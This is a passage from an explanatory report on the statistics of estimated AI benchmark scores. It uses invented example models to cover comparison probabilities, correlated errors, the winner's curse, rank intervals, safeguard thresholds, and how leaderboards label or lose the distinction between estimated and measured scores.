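The ordinary interval misses the true score of 48, but the other two contain it. Across the three assumptions, the estimate ranges from about 50 to 63, and the intervals together span 36.7 to 76.5. This combined range is about 40 points wide, compared with 27 for the ordinary interval, because it includes uncertainty about selection that the ordinary interval leaves out.

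The wider range is not a 90% interval, because nobody knows how likely each assumption is. A report should therefore show the ordinary interval and the extension separately, and state the assumptions behind the extension. Otherwise an analyst could make the range as narrow or wide as they liked without readers noticing. With no assumptions, the range would be 0 to 100, which is correct but useless. For a dangerous-capability test, the range should probably extend upwards as well, in case developers have withheld high scores.

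For an unusual model, the analyst should vary the assumption about which other models provide a fair comparison. They could recalculate the estimate without the model's closest matches, or with the ECI curve instead of BenchPress. If the answers range from 45 to 70, the estimate depends heavily on the method, even if its official interval is narrow. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, since the methods may share a mistake.

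Sometimes it is more useful to start with a decision and work out how large a shift would change it. Suppose a company will only consider models that score at least 60 on Repair. Dogwood's estimate of 63 passes, but Dogwood would fail if selection had inflated the estimate by more than 3 points. Both shifts in the table, 6.4 and 12.8, are larger than that, so the company should run the test before relying on the estimate. If the requirement were 40, selection would have to account for more than 23 points for Dogwood to fail, and a reader could accept that it probably passes without knowing exactly how its developer chooses what to publish.

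## Comparing and ranking models when some scores are estimated

Readers of a leaderboard mostly want to know which model is better. Separate error bars don't show this, because each bar describes one model, and the answer depends on the gap between two models and how their errors combine. In the seawater experiment by Hullman and colleagues, more than half of the people who saw error bars underestimated a probability of about 75% by roughly 50 percentage points.

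### The chance that one model beats another

Suppose there are two invented models, Elm and Fir. Elm has a measured score of 78 on some benchmark, with a standard error of 2. Fir has an estimated score of 80, with a 90% interval of 13.5 points each way, which is typical for BenchPress. If the errors are normally distributed, calculating the chance that Fir is better takes four steps.

1. Subtract the scores. Fir is ahead by 2 points.

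2. Convert Fir's interval to a standard deviation, 13.5 / 1.645 = 8.2 points.

3. Combine the two errors. The difference has a standard deviation of √(2² + 8.2²) = 8.4 points.

4. Divide the gap by this number. Fir is 2 / 8.4 = 0.24 standard deviations ahead, which corresponds to a probability of 59%.

So Fir has the higher score on the chart, but it is only slightly more likely than Elm to be the better model.

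Now suppose a third model, Hazel, has an estimated score of 75 with the same interval as Fir. If their errors are independent, the 5-point gap has a standard deviation of 11.6 points, and Fir has a 67% chance of being better. But when two estimates come from the same method, they tend to be too high or too low together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, much of the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The general formula for the standard deviation of the difference is

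√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.6 it gives 7.3 points, and Fir's chance rises to 75%. The chart looks exactly the same in both cases, because error bars for single models contain no information about the correlation.

### Where shared errors come from

BenchPress builds all its estimates for a benchmark from the same column average, column spread and pair of benchmark factors. If the few models with scores on Browse are unusually good at web tasks, the column average is too high, and so are the Browse estimates for most other models.

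In the ECI, an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty similarly shifts every model's estimated score on that benchmark in the same direction. ARC-AGI has an estimated difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so models with ECI values of 150 and 148 have expected scores of 72% and 63%. If the true difficulty were 147.4, the expected scores would be 63% and 53%. Both estimates would be off by about 10 points, but the gap between them would change by only about 1 point.

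The two anchor models add another shared error, this time to the ECI values. In the earlier example, the anchors moved between two posterior draws, which raised a third model's ECI from 152 to 153.5. A model with a raw value of 3.1, just below the third model's 3.2, would rise from 151 to 152.4, so the gap between the two would barely change. Since Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at 150, another model's interval shows how far that model might be above or below GPT-5.

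Errors can also go in opposite directions, which makes a comparison less certain. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula used by Ho and colleagues predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the error in the difference between them is the sum of the two errors. Two Claude models might both get estimates that are too low, and the difference between them would then be off by much less.

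Shared errors don't cancel when only one score is an estimate. Suppose selective publication has made all the estimates on the benchmark 6.4 points too high, as in the invented coding test. Fir's lead over Hazel stays at 5 points because both scores are estimates. But Fir's corrected estimate is 73.6, below Elm's measured 78, and Fir's chance of beating Elm falls from 59% to 30%.

An analyst can account for the correlation by working directly with the difference between two models' scores. For the ECI, the analyst subtracts one model's expected score from the other's in each posterior draw, then adds the scatter of actual scores. For BenchPress, the analyst hides both models' scores on the same benchmark and records the error in the predicted gap. BenchPress's published interval widths come from errors in single scores, so the correlation can't be calculated from them. The 0.6 used here is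 only an illustration.

### How often BenchPress gets the order right

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how well BenchPress preserves rankings. They hid some known scores and replaced them with estimates. Then, for pairs of models on the same benchmark with at least one estimated score, they checked whether the model with the higher actual score was still ahead. The percentages are medians across benchmarks.

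| True gap between the models | Pairs in the right order | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Any gap | 83.8% | 589,830 |
| At least 1 point | 86.3% | 561,283 |
| At least 2 points | 88.0% | 531,498 |
| At least 5 points | 92.1% | 454,090 |

Pairs with a gap of less than 5 points make up 23% of the total. If the percentages were overall averages instead of medians, BenchPress would have ordered only about 56% of these close pairs correctly, little better than chance.

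The 92.1% applies to pairs whose true scores are at least 5 points apart, and many of those are much further apart. A reader sees only the estimated gap, and a 5-point gap between two estimates doesn't make their order 92% certain. In the Fir and Hazel example, a gap of that size gave a probability of 67% to 75% that the order was right.

Most pairs in this test also combined an estimate with a measured score. The paper says the test hid half of each model's scores, but the number of pairs matches a third, which would make the share of such pairs about four in five. Another test in the paper is closer to a chart on which both scores are estimates. In that test, BenchPress had each model's scores on at most a few chosen benchmarks and had to predict the rest. When the true gap was at least 5 points, it ranked 78.9% of pairs correctly with GPQA Diamond alone, 86.3% with five benchmarks, 88.9%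 with ten, and 86.2% with ten cheap ones. These results are somewhat inflated because the search chose the benchmarks that did best on this measure and the revealed scores counted as correct.

Finding the best models is harder than ordering a typical pair. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared the top tenth of each completed ranking with the true top tenth, the median overlap was 72.4%, compared with 79.3% for the top fifth and 83.9% for the top 30%. The average benchmark in the matrix has scores for only about 20 models, so the top tenth is usually about two models, and one mistake can halve the overlap.

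### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose ten models would all score exactly 50 on a benchmark, and their estimated scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten will average about 62.6, because sorting puts the model with the largest upward error at the top. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the highest estimate is still about 8 points too high on average.

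On a leaderboard that mixes measured and estimated scores, this favours the estimates because they vary more. Suppose five of the ten equal models have measured scores with a standard error of 2, and the other five have estimates. An estimate will rank first about nine times out of ten.

Measured scores have the same problem on a smaller scale. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied a version of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 models and 500 tasks, where two models tied for first at 79.2%. They ranked the models on each of 5,000 random samples of 268 tasks and measured how far the winner's score in a sample exceeded the same model's score on all 500 tasks. They then scaled the result down, because luck matters more in smaller samples, and concluded that the top score was overstated by 0.9 points. That is more than the median increase of 0.8 points across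 the 13 times the top score on this benchmark rose in 2025.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place model's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the first-place model's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

A shortage of data can make the problem more serious for estimated scores. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes an invented case in which a prediction model is accurate overall but badly wrong where there are few observations. The option with the highest predicted benefit is in that region, and its actual benefit is zero. The equivalent on a leaderboard would be a model that ranks first because of one or two odd scores.

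### How shrinking can hide an exceptional model

The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. Suppose models' true scores vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and the errors in the raw estimates have the same standard deviation. On average, half of a model's lead over 50 is then luck. Models with a raw estimate of 70 will have true scores that average 60, so an analyst should lower their estimates to 60. After this adjustment, the top estimate will no longer be too high on average.

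But shrinking makes the estimate worse for a model that really is exceptional. Suppose a model's true score and raw estimate are both 75. Shrinking lowers the estimate to 62.5, with a 90% interval from 53 to 72, which misses the true score. Since measured scores usually appear without shrinking, the model would also rank below a rival with a measured score of 68.

BenchPress similarly penalises large factors, which pulls its correction for a model's particular strengths towards zero. The penalty doesn't pull down the model's general level, so a model that is strong on everything loses less than one that is outstanding at a single kind of task. The ECI ignores such strengths altogether, but it doesn't shrink general ability towards an average, because Epoch AI gives every ability value within a very wide range the same starting probability.

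Someone picking the top model from a long list should prefer shrunk estimates, because the model they pick is then less likely to score below its estimate. Raw estimates could still help someone looking for outliers decide which models to test. In both cases, it helps to check a method's top picks by hiding some known scores and comparing the highest estimates with the actual results. The overlap figures for BenchPress show how many of the top models it finds, but not whether it overrates them.

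### Intervals for differences and ranks

The most direct way to display a comparison of two models is to show an interval around the difference between their scores. If the errors of Fir and Hazel have a correlation of 0.6, the three 90% intervals are as follows.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | 90% interval | Chance that the first model is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir minus Elm | 2 | −12 to 16 | 59% |
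| Fir minus Hazel | 5 | −7 to 17 | 75% |
| Elm minus Hazel | 3 | −11 to 17 | 64% |

Under a common rule, the order of two models is settled only if the interval excludes zero. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses this rule. None of these three comparisons meets it, but a 75% chance may be enough for someone who has to choose a model today.

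With many models there are too many pairs to plot, so a chart usually has to compare every model with one reference model. The boulder experiments suggest that people do better when an interval shows the quantity they need. But those experiments used a separate interval for each boulder, so they support plotting score differences only indirectly.

An interval for a model's rank gives the range of places it could hold on the whole leaderboard. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build one by testing each model against every other. If two of ten models are significantly better than Cedar and four are significantly worse, Cedar's interval is 3rd to 6th. The tests need a correction for the number of comparisons, and a stricter one if all the models' intervals have to be right at the same time.

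The result also depends on what counts as an independent observation. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt. The models were clearly distinguishable when every answer was treated as a separate observation, but when each subject was treated as one observation, the intervals overlapped and three different models could have been fourth. The analysis by subject addresses how the models would compare on new subjects, which is usually closer to what readers want to know than how they compare on these particular questions. Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest ignoring differences too small to matter in practice, such as 2 points.

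An estimated score has no individual answers to test, but an analyst can draw a full set of scores from the joint distribution and rank the models. After repeating this thousands of times, the analyst can report the middle 80% or 90% of each model's ranks. Xu and colleagues do this for measured scores, drawing tasks instead of scores. The 80% intervals for the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified both ran from 1st to 6th place. They then grouped models whose intervals had at least one rank in common, which put 13 models in the top group. They claim only that 500 tasks can't establish the order of these 13 models, not that the models are equally good.

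Rank intervals can be so wide that readers learn very little from them. With the significance rule, Elm, Fir and Hazel would each get an interval from 1st to 3rd. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (2021) proposes summarizing the whole list by the share of possible orders that the models' intervals allow. If A's interval overlaps B's and B's overlaps C's, but A's lies entirely above C's, three of the six possible orders remain.

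Hospital rankings have had the same problem for longer. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* warns that intervals around each hospital's risk give little information about how uncertain its rank is, and notes that the Swedish knee replacement register routinely publishes intervals for ranks. The review *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* says league tables may make differences between hospitals seem larger than they are. That warning is relevant to AI leaderboards, but it is a reviewer's judgement about plain rankings and doesn't show that rank intervals would correct the impression.

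### Rank probabilities and joint animations

A table of probabilities includes information that a rank interval omits, such as each model's chance of being the best. In the example, that chance is about 50% for Fir, 35% for Elm and 15% for Hazel. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders stayed in first place in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples that Xu and colleagues drew, and the third-place model came first in 26.4%.

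A model's chance of being best can be misleading by itself, because a more uncertain score can increase that chance. Suppose two models have measured scores of 60, each with a standard error of 2, and a third has an estimated score of 58 with a standard deviation of 8.2.

| Model's score | Chance of 1st | Chance of 2nd | Chance of 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, measured | 32% | 45% | 23% |
| 60, measured | 32% | 45% | 23% |
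| 58, estimated | 35% | 11% | 54% |

The model whose score is estimated has the lowest score but the highest chance of being best. It is also by far the most likely to be worst.

Medical researchers face this problem in network meta-analysis, which compares treatments that were not all tested against each other. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* advises against ranking treatments only by their chance of being best, since this can favour treatments with little evidence. In an example from *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments*, one clot-dissolving treatment had a 51.7% chance of being the most effective, against 21.5% for the next, but the difference between them was probably too small to matter to patients. *Network meta-analysis explained* recommends showing the probabilities of all ranks, or ranks with intervals, next to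 the estimated differences. This is good statistical advice that a capability report could easily follow, but it isn't evidence that readers understand such tables.

Of these displays, HOPs have the best evidence from readers. Each frame must show one joint draw for all the models, so that shared errors move the estimated scores together. Fir would then be above Hazel in about 75 of 100 frames. If the designer sampled each model's score separately, Fir would be above Hazel in only about 67. Measured scores would hardly move, which also gives viewers a sense of which results are solid.

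In the seawater experiment, people judged the order of two or three quantities much more accurately with HOPs than with error bars. Kale and colleagues also tested frames with 12 monthly job figures, but viewers judged the overall trend and did not have to track separate items, so it is unclear whether people could follow ten named models that keep changing places. An interactive chart could animate two or three models chosen by the reader and show the pairwise probabilities beside them.

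### When a score has to pass a threshold

Some decisions depend on whether a model's score reaches a threshold, regardless of how the model ranks against others. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 60 or more on a test of dangerous skills. If a new model has an estimated score of 50, with the usual standard deviation of 8.2 points, its chance of reaching 60 is about 11%.

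Whether an 11% probability is high enough to justify adding safeguards depends on how bad each mistake would be. If adding needless safeguards causes a loss of F and omitting needed ones causes a loss of M, the company should add them when the probability is above F / (F + M).

| Cost of missing safeguards compared with needless ones | Act if the probability is above | Act if the estimate is above |
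|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 80% | 66.9 |
| The same | 50% | 60 |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 49.5 |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 40.9 |

The company can ignore an estimate of 50 if missing a danger is as bad as a false alarm, but the same estimate should trigger the safeguards if missing a danger is nine times as bad.

An error bar can lead people to adopt a decision rule without noticing. The 90% interval here runs from 36.5 to 63.5, so a company that acts whenever the interval reaches 60 would act, while one that waits until the whole interval is above 60 would not. The first company is willing to act on a 5% chance that the true score is above 60, which makes sense if a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The second requires a 95% chance, as if false alarms were 19 times as bad as missed dangers.

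The company can also run the test. Suppose it would lose 10 units by adding needless safeguards and 90 by leaving out necessary ones. With an estimated score of 50, the expected loss is 8.9 units if it adds the safeguards and 10.0 if it leaves them out. A test that would settle the matter is then worth running if it costs up to 8.9 units. With an estimated score of 30, the expected loss from leaving the safeguards out is only about 0.01 units, so the test is hardly worth running for this purpose.

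Shared errors are more dangerous here than in a comparison of two estimates, because they shift the estimates but not the threshold. If developers have withheld worrying results and all the estimates are 6.4 points too low, this model's chance of reaching 60 is 33% instead of 11%. With every estimate too low, the company could miss several dangerous models at once.

Readers probably shouldn't have to do these calculations by eye. In the sports experiment by Kale and colleagues, the display that produced the best probability estimates did not clearly produce the best decisions. In their pilot studies, people were more willing to pay for the new player when doing so was described as making a gain more certain. A report that uses an estimated score for a safety trigger should therefore print the probability that the score passes the threshold, and the company should decide, before seeing the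 estimate, how high that probability must be for it to act.

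## Marking a score as estimated, and what happens when the label is lost

A company that ties safeguards to a score of 60 also needs to know whether anyone has run the test, which an error bar doesn't show. For example, two models could look identical on a chart, both at 70 with 90% intervals of about 5 points each way, even though one got 140 of 200 questions right and nobody tested the other. The untested model's 70 would be a BenchPress estimate with a low risk score.

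An unexpected weakness on this test would already be reflected in the first model's score, but in the second model it would stay hidden until someone ran the test. An estimate also adds no new evidence about the model. If Cedar's estimated 50 on Browse is averaged with its measured scores on Maths and Repair, the average seems to cover three tests but covers only two. If a researcher uses estimated scores to study how closely Browse and Maths agree, some of the agreement will come from the estimation method.

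A wider bar doesn't solve the problem, because readers would think the score had been poorly measured. They may also pay little attention to width. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed people a UK unemployment figure with either its 95% range, one half as wide or one twice as wide. The width had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was. Each person saw only one range, though, and differences between bars on the same chart are probably easier to notice.

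### Ways to mark an estimate

A chart designer has several ways to separate Cedar's estimate from the measured scores around it.

| Mark | How Cedar's Browse score would look | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow mark | An empty circle at 50 among filled ones | Hard to see on a small or crowded chart |
| Dashes | A dashed error bar | Dashes often stand for forecasts |
| Fading | A pale dot and bar | Can make the model look unimportant |
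| Separate panel | A second panel headed "Not run" | Makes it harder to compare with Dogwood |
| Text label | "Not run" next to the dot | Takes up space when there are many estimates |
| Range without a point | A band from 36.5 to 63.5 | Hides that the middle is more likely than the ends |
| Blank | A gap where the score would be | Gives no help with the comparison |

Readers often don't understand a special style without a key. *Evaluating Sketchy Lines for the Visualization of Qualitative Uncertainty* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues, 2012) reports a series of studies with 1,136 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. In the first, participants saw a bar chart, a family tree, a map of buried pipes or another diagram in which some lines wobbled as if drawn by hand. The researchers asked what these lines meant. Only 12% of the interpretations involved uncertainty. The most common kind,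 at 37%, was that a wobbly line stood for a different relationship from a straight one.

Another group chose the meaning of wobbly lines from a list, and 22% picked uncertainty. That share was 29% for abstract diagrams and 9% for maps, where a wobbly line could be the true shape of a pipe or railway. For blurred lines, 23% picked uncertainty. The list had no option for a value that nobody had measured, so even the people who chose "uncertainty" may not have understood such a line as marking an estimated score.

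When participants knew that the styles stood for uncertainty, they chose dashes 68% of the time, blur 15%, grey 13% and wobbly lines 3%. Many liked dashes because they were easy to notice, and some found wobbly lines unprofessional. People also seem to come up with dashes on their own. In *Perception of Line Attributes for Visualization*, participants drew their own lines to show uncertainty, and dashes were among the most common choices. But these drawings show only what people draw when they already know the meaning.

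Boukhelifa and colleagues also found that people could reliably distinguish only three or four levels of each style. A hollow or dashed mark can therefore separate estimated scores from measured ones, but a designer shouldn't use 20 shades of grey to show how reliable each estimate is.

The word "estimated" may not make readers see a number as less certain. In an experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, about 1,200 people each read one of eight versions of a news article about a fall in unemployment. People who read that it had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" did not see the number as more uncertain than people who read "116,000" did. The word is also ambiguous in capability reports. Artificial Analysis calls its Progress Index an "item response theory estimate", where "estimate" refers to a general ability calculated from test results. "Not run" has only one meaning, which makes it the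 better label, although the experiment didn't test it.

Another version of the article gave only a range, "between 17,000 and 215,000". People trusted this about half a point less than the plain number, while adding a range to the 116,000 made no significant difference to trust. But giving only a range for an estimated score has the advantage that nobody can copy a single number from it and present it as a result.

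A hollow dot labeled "not run" seems the best choice for most charts. In the scatterplot experiment by Sarma and colleagues, people used hollow circles successfully after a short explanation. The label supplies that explanation and stays with the dot if someone crops the legend out of a screenshot.

### How the Artificial Analysis label got lost

Artificial Analysis has published some Intelligence Index scores before testing the models itself, and its website marked them "Estimate (independent evaluation forthcoming)". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows what can happen when someone reuses such scores.

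The post estimates how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability is falling. Its author took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and ability scores from the Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time. For each of a series of index scores (5, 10, 15 and so on), the author fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implied that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines implied a fall of about 60-fold a year.

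The author downloaded the scores through Artificial Analysis's API, which didn't clearly mark the estimates, so the author left them in. The author listed this as a limitation and said it was unclear how Artificial Analysis had calculated the estimates. A commenter called this a potentially significant issue, because the early parts of the trend lines came from "a source we know nothing about".

GPT-4 shows why the objection was reasonable. With an index score of 21.5, it was the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, so it starts four of the nine lines in the weighted average. Those four have 40% of the weight. The author didn't know which scores were estimates, so GPT-4's may have been one of them. Even a small error can matter, because it can move a model across a threshold. The website rounded Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score up to 50, but the API gave it as 49.9, so the model missed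 the group for 50.

The author replied that the scores looked reasonable and that recent models, most of which Artificial Analysis had tested itself, gave similar results. With data from July 2024 onwards, the median was 17-fold a year and the weighted average about 70-fold. The published slopes also support the author. The four lines that start with GPT-4 average about 15-fold a year and the other five well over 100-fold, so dropping the GPT-4 lines would raise the headline figure.

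So the estimates probably didn't create the author's result, but the author could check this only indirectly. If the API had marked the estimates, the author could have removed them and repeated the analysis.

The warning also became harder to find as the result spread. The post's summary gives the 16-fold and 60-fold figures without mentioning estimated scores, which come up only in an appendix. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's page of the same title repeats those figures and links to the forum for the full text.

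Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, keeps an online gallery of model designs that includes their Intelligence Index scores. If Artificial Analysis shows an estimate while its own test is pending, the gallery records the estimate (Raschka, 2026). The gallery also stores the date of each download, never mixes scores from different versions of the index, and enters "N/A" when a model has no score on the current version. Only 15 of its 110 models had a current score on 2 November 2026. In describing the method, Raschka doesn't mention any mark that would show which of the 15, if any, are estimates.

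### What Artificial Analysis publishes now

In the Artificial Analysis API documentation from December 2026, a missing score appears as "null", which means "not measured" or "not applicable", never zero. Artificial Analysis also has six indices for fields such as law and finance, and it leaves these blank for any model that lacks a score on one of the required tests.

In the Artificial Analysis API, an Intelligence Index score is either a number or null, and none of the fields listed for each model in the specification marks a score as estimated. Artificial Analysis could add such a field, since responses already include the version of the index. Another field marks security models that aren't publicly available, because their cybersecurity scores aren't directly comparable with those of other models. It isn't clear from the documentation whether the API still includes estimates. If it does,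 users can't tell them from measured scores.

Other services can lose a label in the same way. OpenRouter, a service for accessing AI models, passes on these scores in a format called *AABenchmarkEntry*, which also gives the Intelligence Index as a number or null. Artificial Analysis requires anyone who reuses its data to credit it, but a visible byline or link is enough.

The method behind the estimates is also hard to find. The overview in Artificial Analysis's current methodology lists the index's tests, their weights and how often each one runs, but it doesn't explain how to estimate a score for a model that hasn't been tested on them. Without the method, nobody can calculate an interval for such an estimate or judge whether it is likely too high.

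### Why authors leave uncertainty out

Chart authors often leave out uncertainty even when they think readers should see it. *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (Hullman, 2019) examined 612 charts from news organisations, polling groups and statistical agencies. Of these, 449 were meant to let readers draw conclusions beyond the plotted data, but only 14 charts showed uncertainty.

Hullman then surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 well-known designers. Most respondents agreed that presenting uncertainty is important, yet nearly half had planned or tried to show it in the previous year and then left it out. The most common reasons among 85 respondents were as follows:

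| Reason for leaving uncertainty out | Share |
|---|---|
| It might confuse or overwhelm readers | 62% |
| The author had no information about the uncertainty | 47% |
| The author didn't know how to calculate it | 26% |
| It might make the data seem questionable | 17% |

The respondents volunteered through Twitter, so they were probably more interested in uncertainty than most chart authors. A better data record can address only the second reason. Someone who downloads a bare score of 50 has no interval to plot and can't tell that the score needs one.

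Many of the designers interviewed thought that a chart should deliver a clear message and that uncertainty gets in the way, an attitude that would be harder to change. They trusted that an analyst had already checked the data and expected readers to do the same. A journalist joked about uncertainty that "we only show it when we want to conclude the opposite". One survey respondent said that politicians found charts with uncertainty less convincing because other analysts never included it. Leaderboards could face similar pressure if their competitors publish estimates as plain numbers.

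### Whether disclosure reduces trust

The fear of making data look questionable is only partly justified. Van der Bles and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some also saw a range, and some read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows their average ratings.

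| Version | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as more uncertain without significantly reducing their trust in it. The verbal statement reduced trust by one point. Across all four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and verbal statements lowered it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source.

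The researchers also worked with BBC News, which randomly showed readers of its website different versions of a real article. One version gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and another as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people who answered questions afterwards, those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly more uncertain but trusted it about as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results for COVID-19 statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people. In that experiment, a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

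These averages can hide disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

These results are a good reason for capability reports to print a numerical range instead of a vague warning, but they are weaker evidence about the label "not run". The participants learned how precise an official statistic was, whereas a reader of Cedar's score learns that there was no test. That may well lower trust in the score, and it should. The results are more reassuring for a publisher worried about its reputation, although readers might be more suspicious of a company that estimates its own model's score than of civil servants.

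### Publishing an estimate or leaving a gap

RankedAGI, a leaderboard of 212 models and 72 benchmarks, has results for only 16% of the possible model-benchmark pairs and estimates the rest. It argues that an average of only the available scores would depend too much on which benchmarks each model was run on.

There's AI For That's *AI model leaderboard* has this problem because it leaves gaps and averages the remaining scores. Grok 3 Think averages 85.8 over three of eight benchmarks and ranks just above GPT 5.1, which averages 85.5 over four. But GPT 5.1 scored higher on both of the tests they share, with 88.1% against 84.6% on GPQA Diamond and 94.6% against 93.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics test. It ranks lower mainly because its average includes 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, for which Grok 3 Think has no score. The site prints "3/8" and "4/8" next to the averages, so readers can see the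 gaps, but the ranking does not adjust for them.

RankedAGI marks its estimates more thoroughly than most. Estimates are hidden until a reader switches them on, and then appear in faint or italic type with a green, amber or red dot for confidence. The site never uses one estimate to calculate another. In its overall scores, a measured result has a trust value of 1, and an estimate has a trust value of 0.75 times its confidence. The site leaves estimates with a confidence below 0.35 out of these scores.

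Even so, estimates can outweigh actual results in a total when there are enough of them. The site's coding score has results for 19% of its cells. If every estimate had a confidence of 0.6 and all the benchmarks counted equally, each estimate would have a trust value of 0.45, and estimates would supply about two-thirds of the weight (before the site's other adjustments). The site also sets a minimum for a strong model's estimate, which can only raise scores. It tests its estimates by hiding known results, but its explanation of the method includes no error figures.

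The main argument for leaving a gap is that nobody can mistake it for a result. A gap also gives developers less reason to withhold bad scores. A leaderboard that fills gaps automatically with the crude method would have given Dogwood's developer 15 extra points for hiding its Repair score. Testers can also see from a gap that a test still needs running, which they may miss in a full table.

A publisher can get most of the benefits of both gaps and estimates by storing measured and estimated scores in separate columns. Someone who copies only the measured scores then gets a gap wherever a score is missing. A composite that needs complete rows can use the estimates, and its publisher can state how much of each total comes from them. If a model has very few results, or its developer has probably withheld the score, a gap or a sensitivity range is better than a single estimate.

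### A worked entry for Cedar

On the chart, Cedar's Browse score is a hollow dot at 50 with a bar from 36.5 to 63.5. The text beside it reads "Not run. Estimate 50 (36–64)", with the ends rounded outwards. A short caption explains the marks:

> Filled dots are test results. Hollow dots are estimates, based on other scores, for models that nobody has run on Browse. If someone ran one of these models on Browse once, its score should fall inside the bar about nine times in ten. The bars do not account for scores that developers withheld.

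The data record behind the dot contains the same information in a form that software can read.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | Cedar |
| Benchmark | Browse, version 1 |
| Measured score | null |
| Status | Not run, because of cost |
| Estimated score | 50 |
| Interval | 36.5 to 63.5 |
| Interval type | 90% prediction interval for a single run |
| Inputs | Cedar's scores on Maths (82) and Repair (61), and other models' scores in the matrix of 1 December 2026 |
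| Method | BenchPress with two factors, interval calibrated on hidden scores |
| Assumption | Developers did not choose which scores to publish by how good they were |
| Date calculated | 2 December 2026 |

The status field needs at least three options: "measured", "not run" and "no published score". Dogwood's Repair score belongs under the third, because an outsider can't know whether the developer ran the test. A researcher can see from the list of inputs that this estimate shouldn't be used as evidence that Browse agrees with Maths. Without the date and the version of the matrix, no one else could repeat the calculation once new scores arrive.

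If someone later runs Browse on Cedar and gets 44, the publisher enters 44 as the measured score and changes the status to "measured", but keeps the old estimate and its interval. After a few dozen such updates, anyone can check whether about 90% of the measured scores fell inside their intervals.
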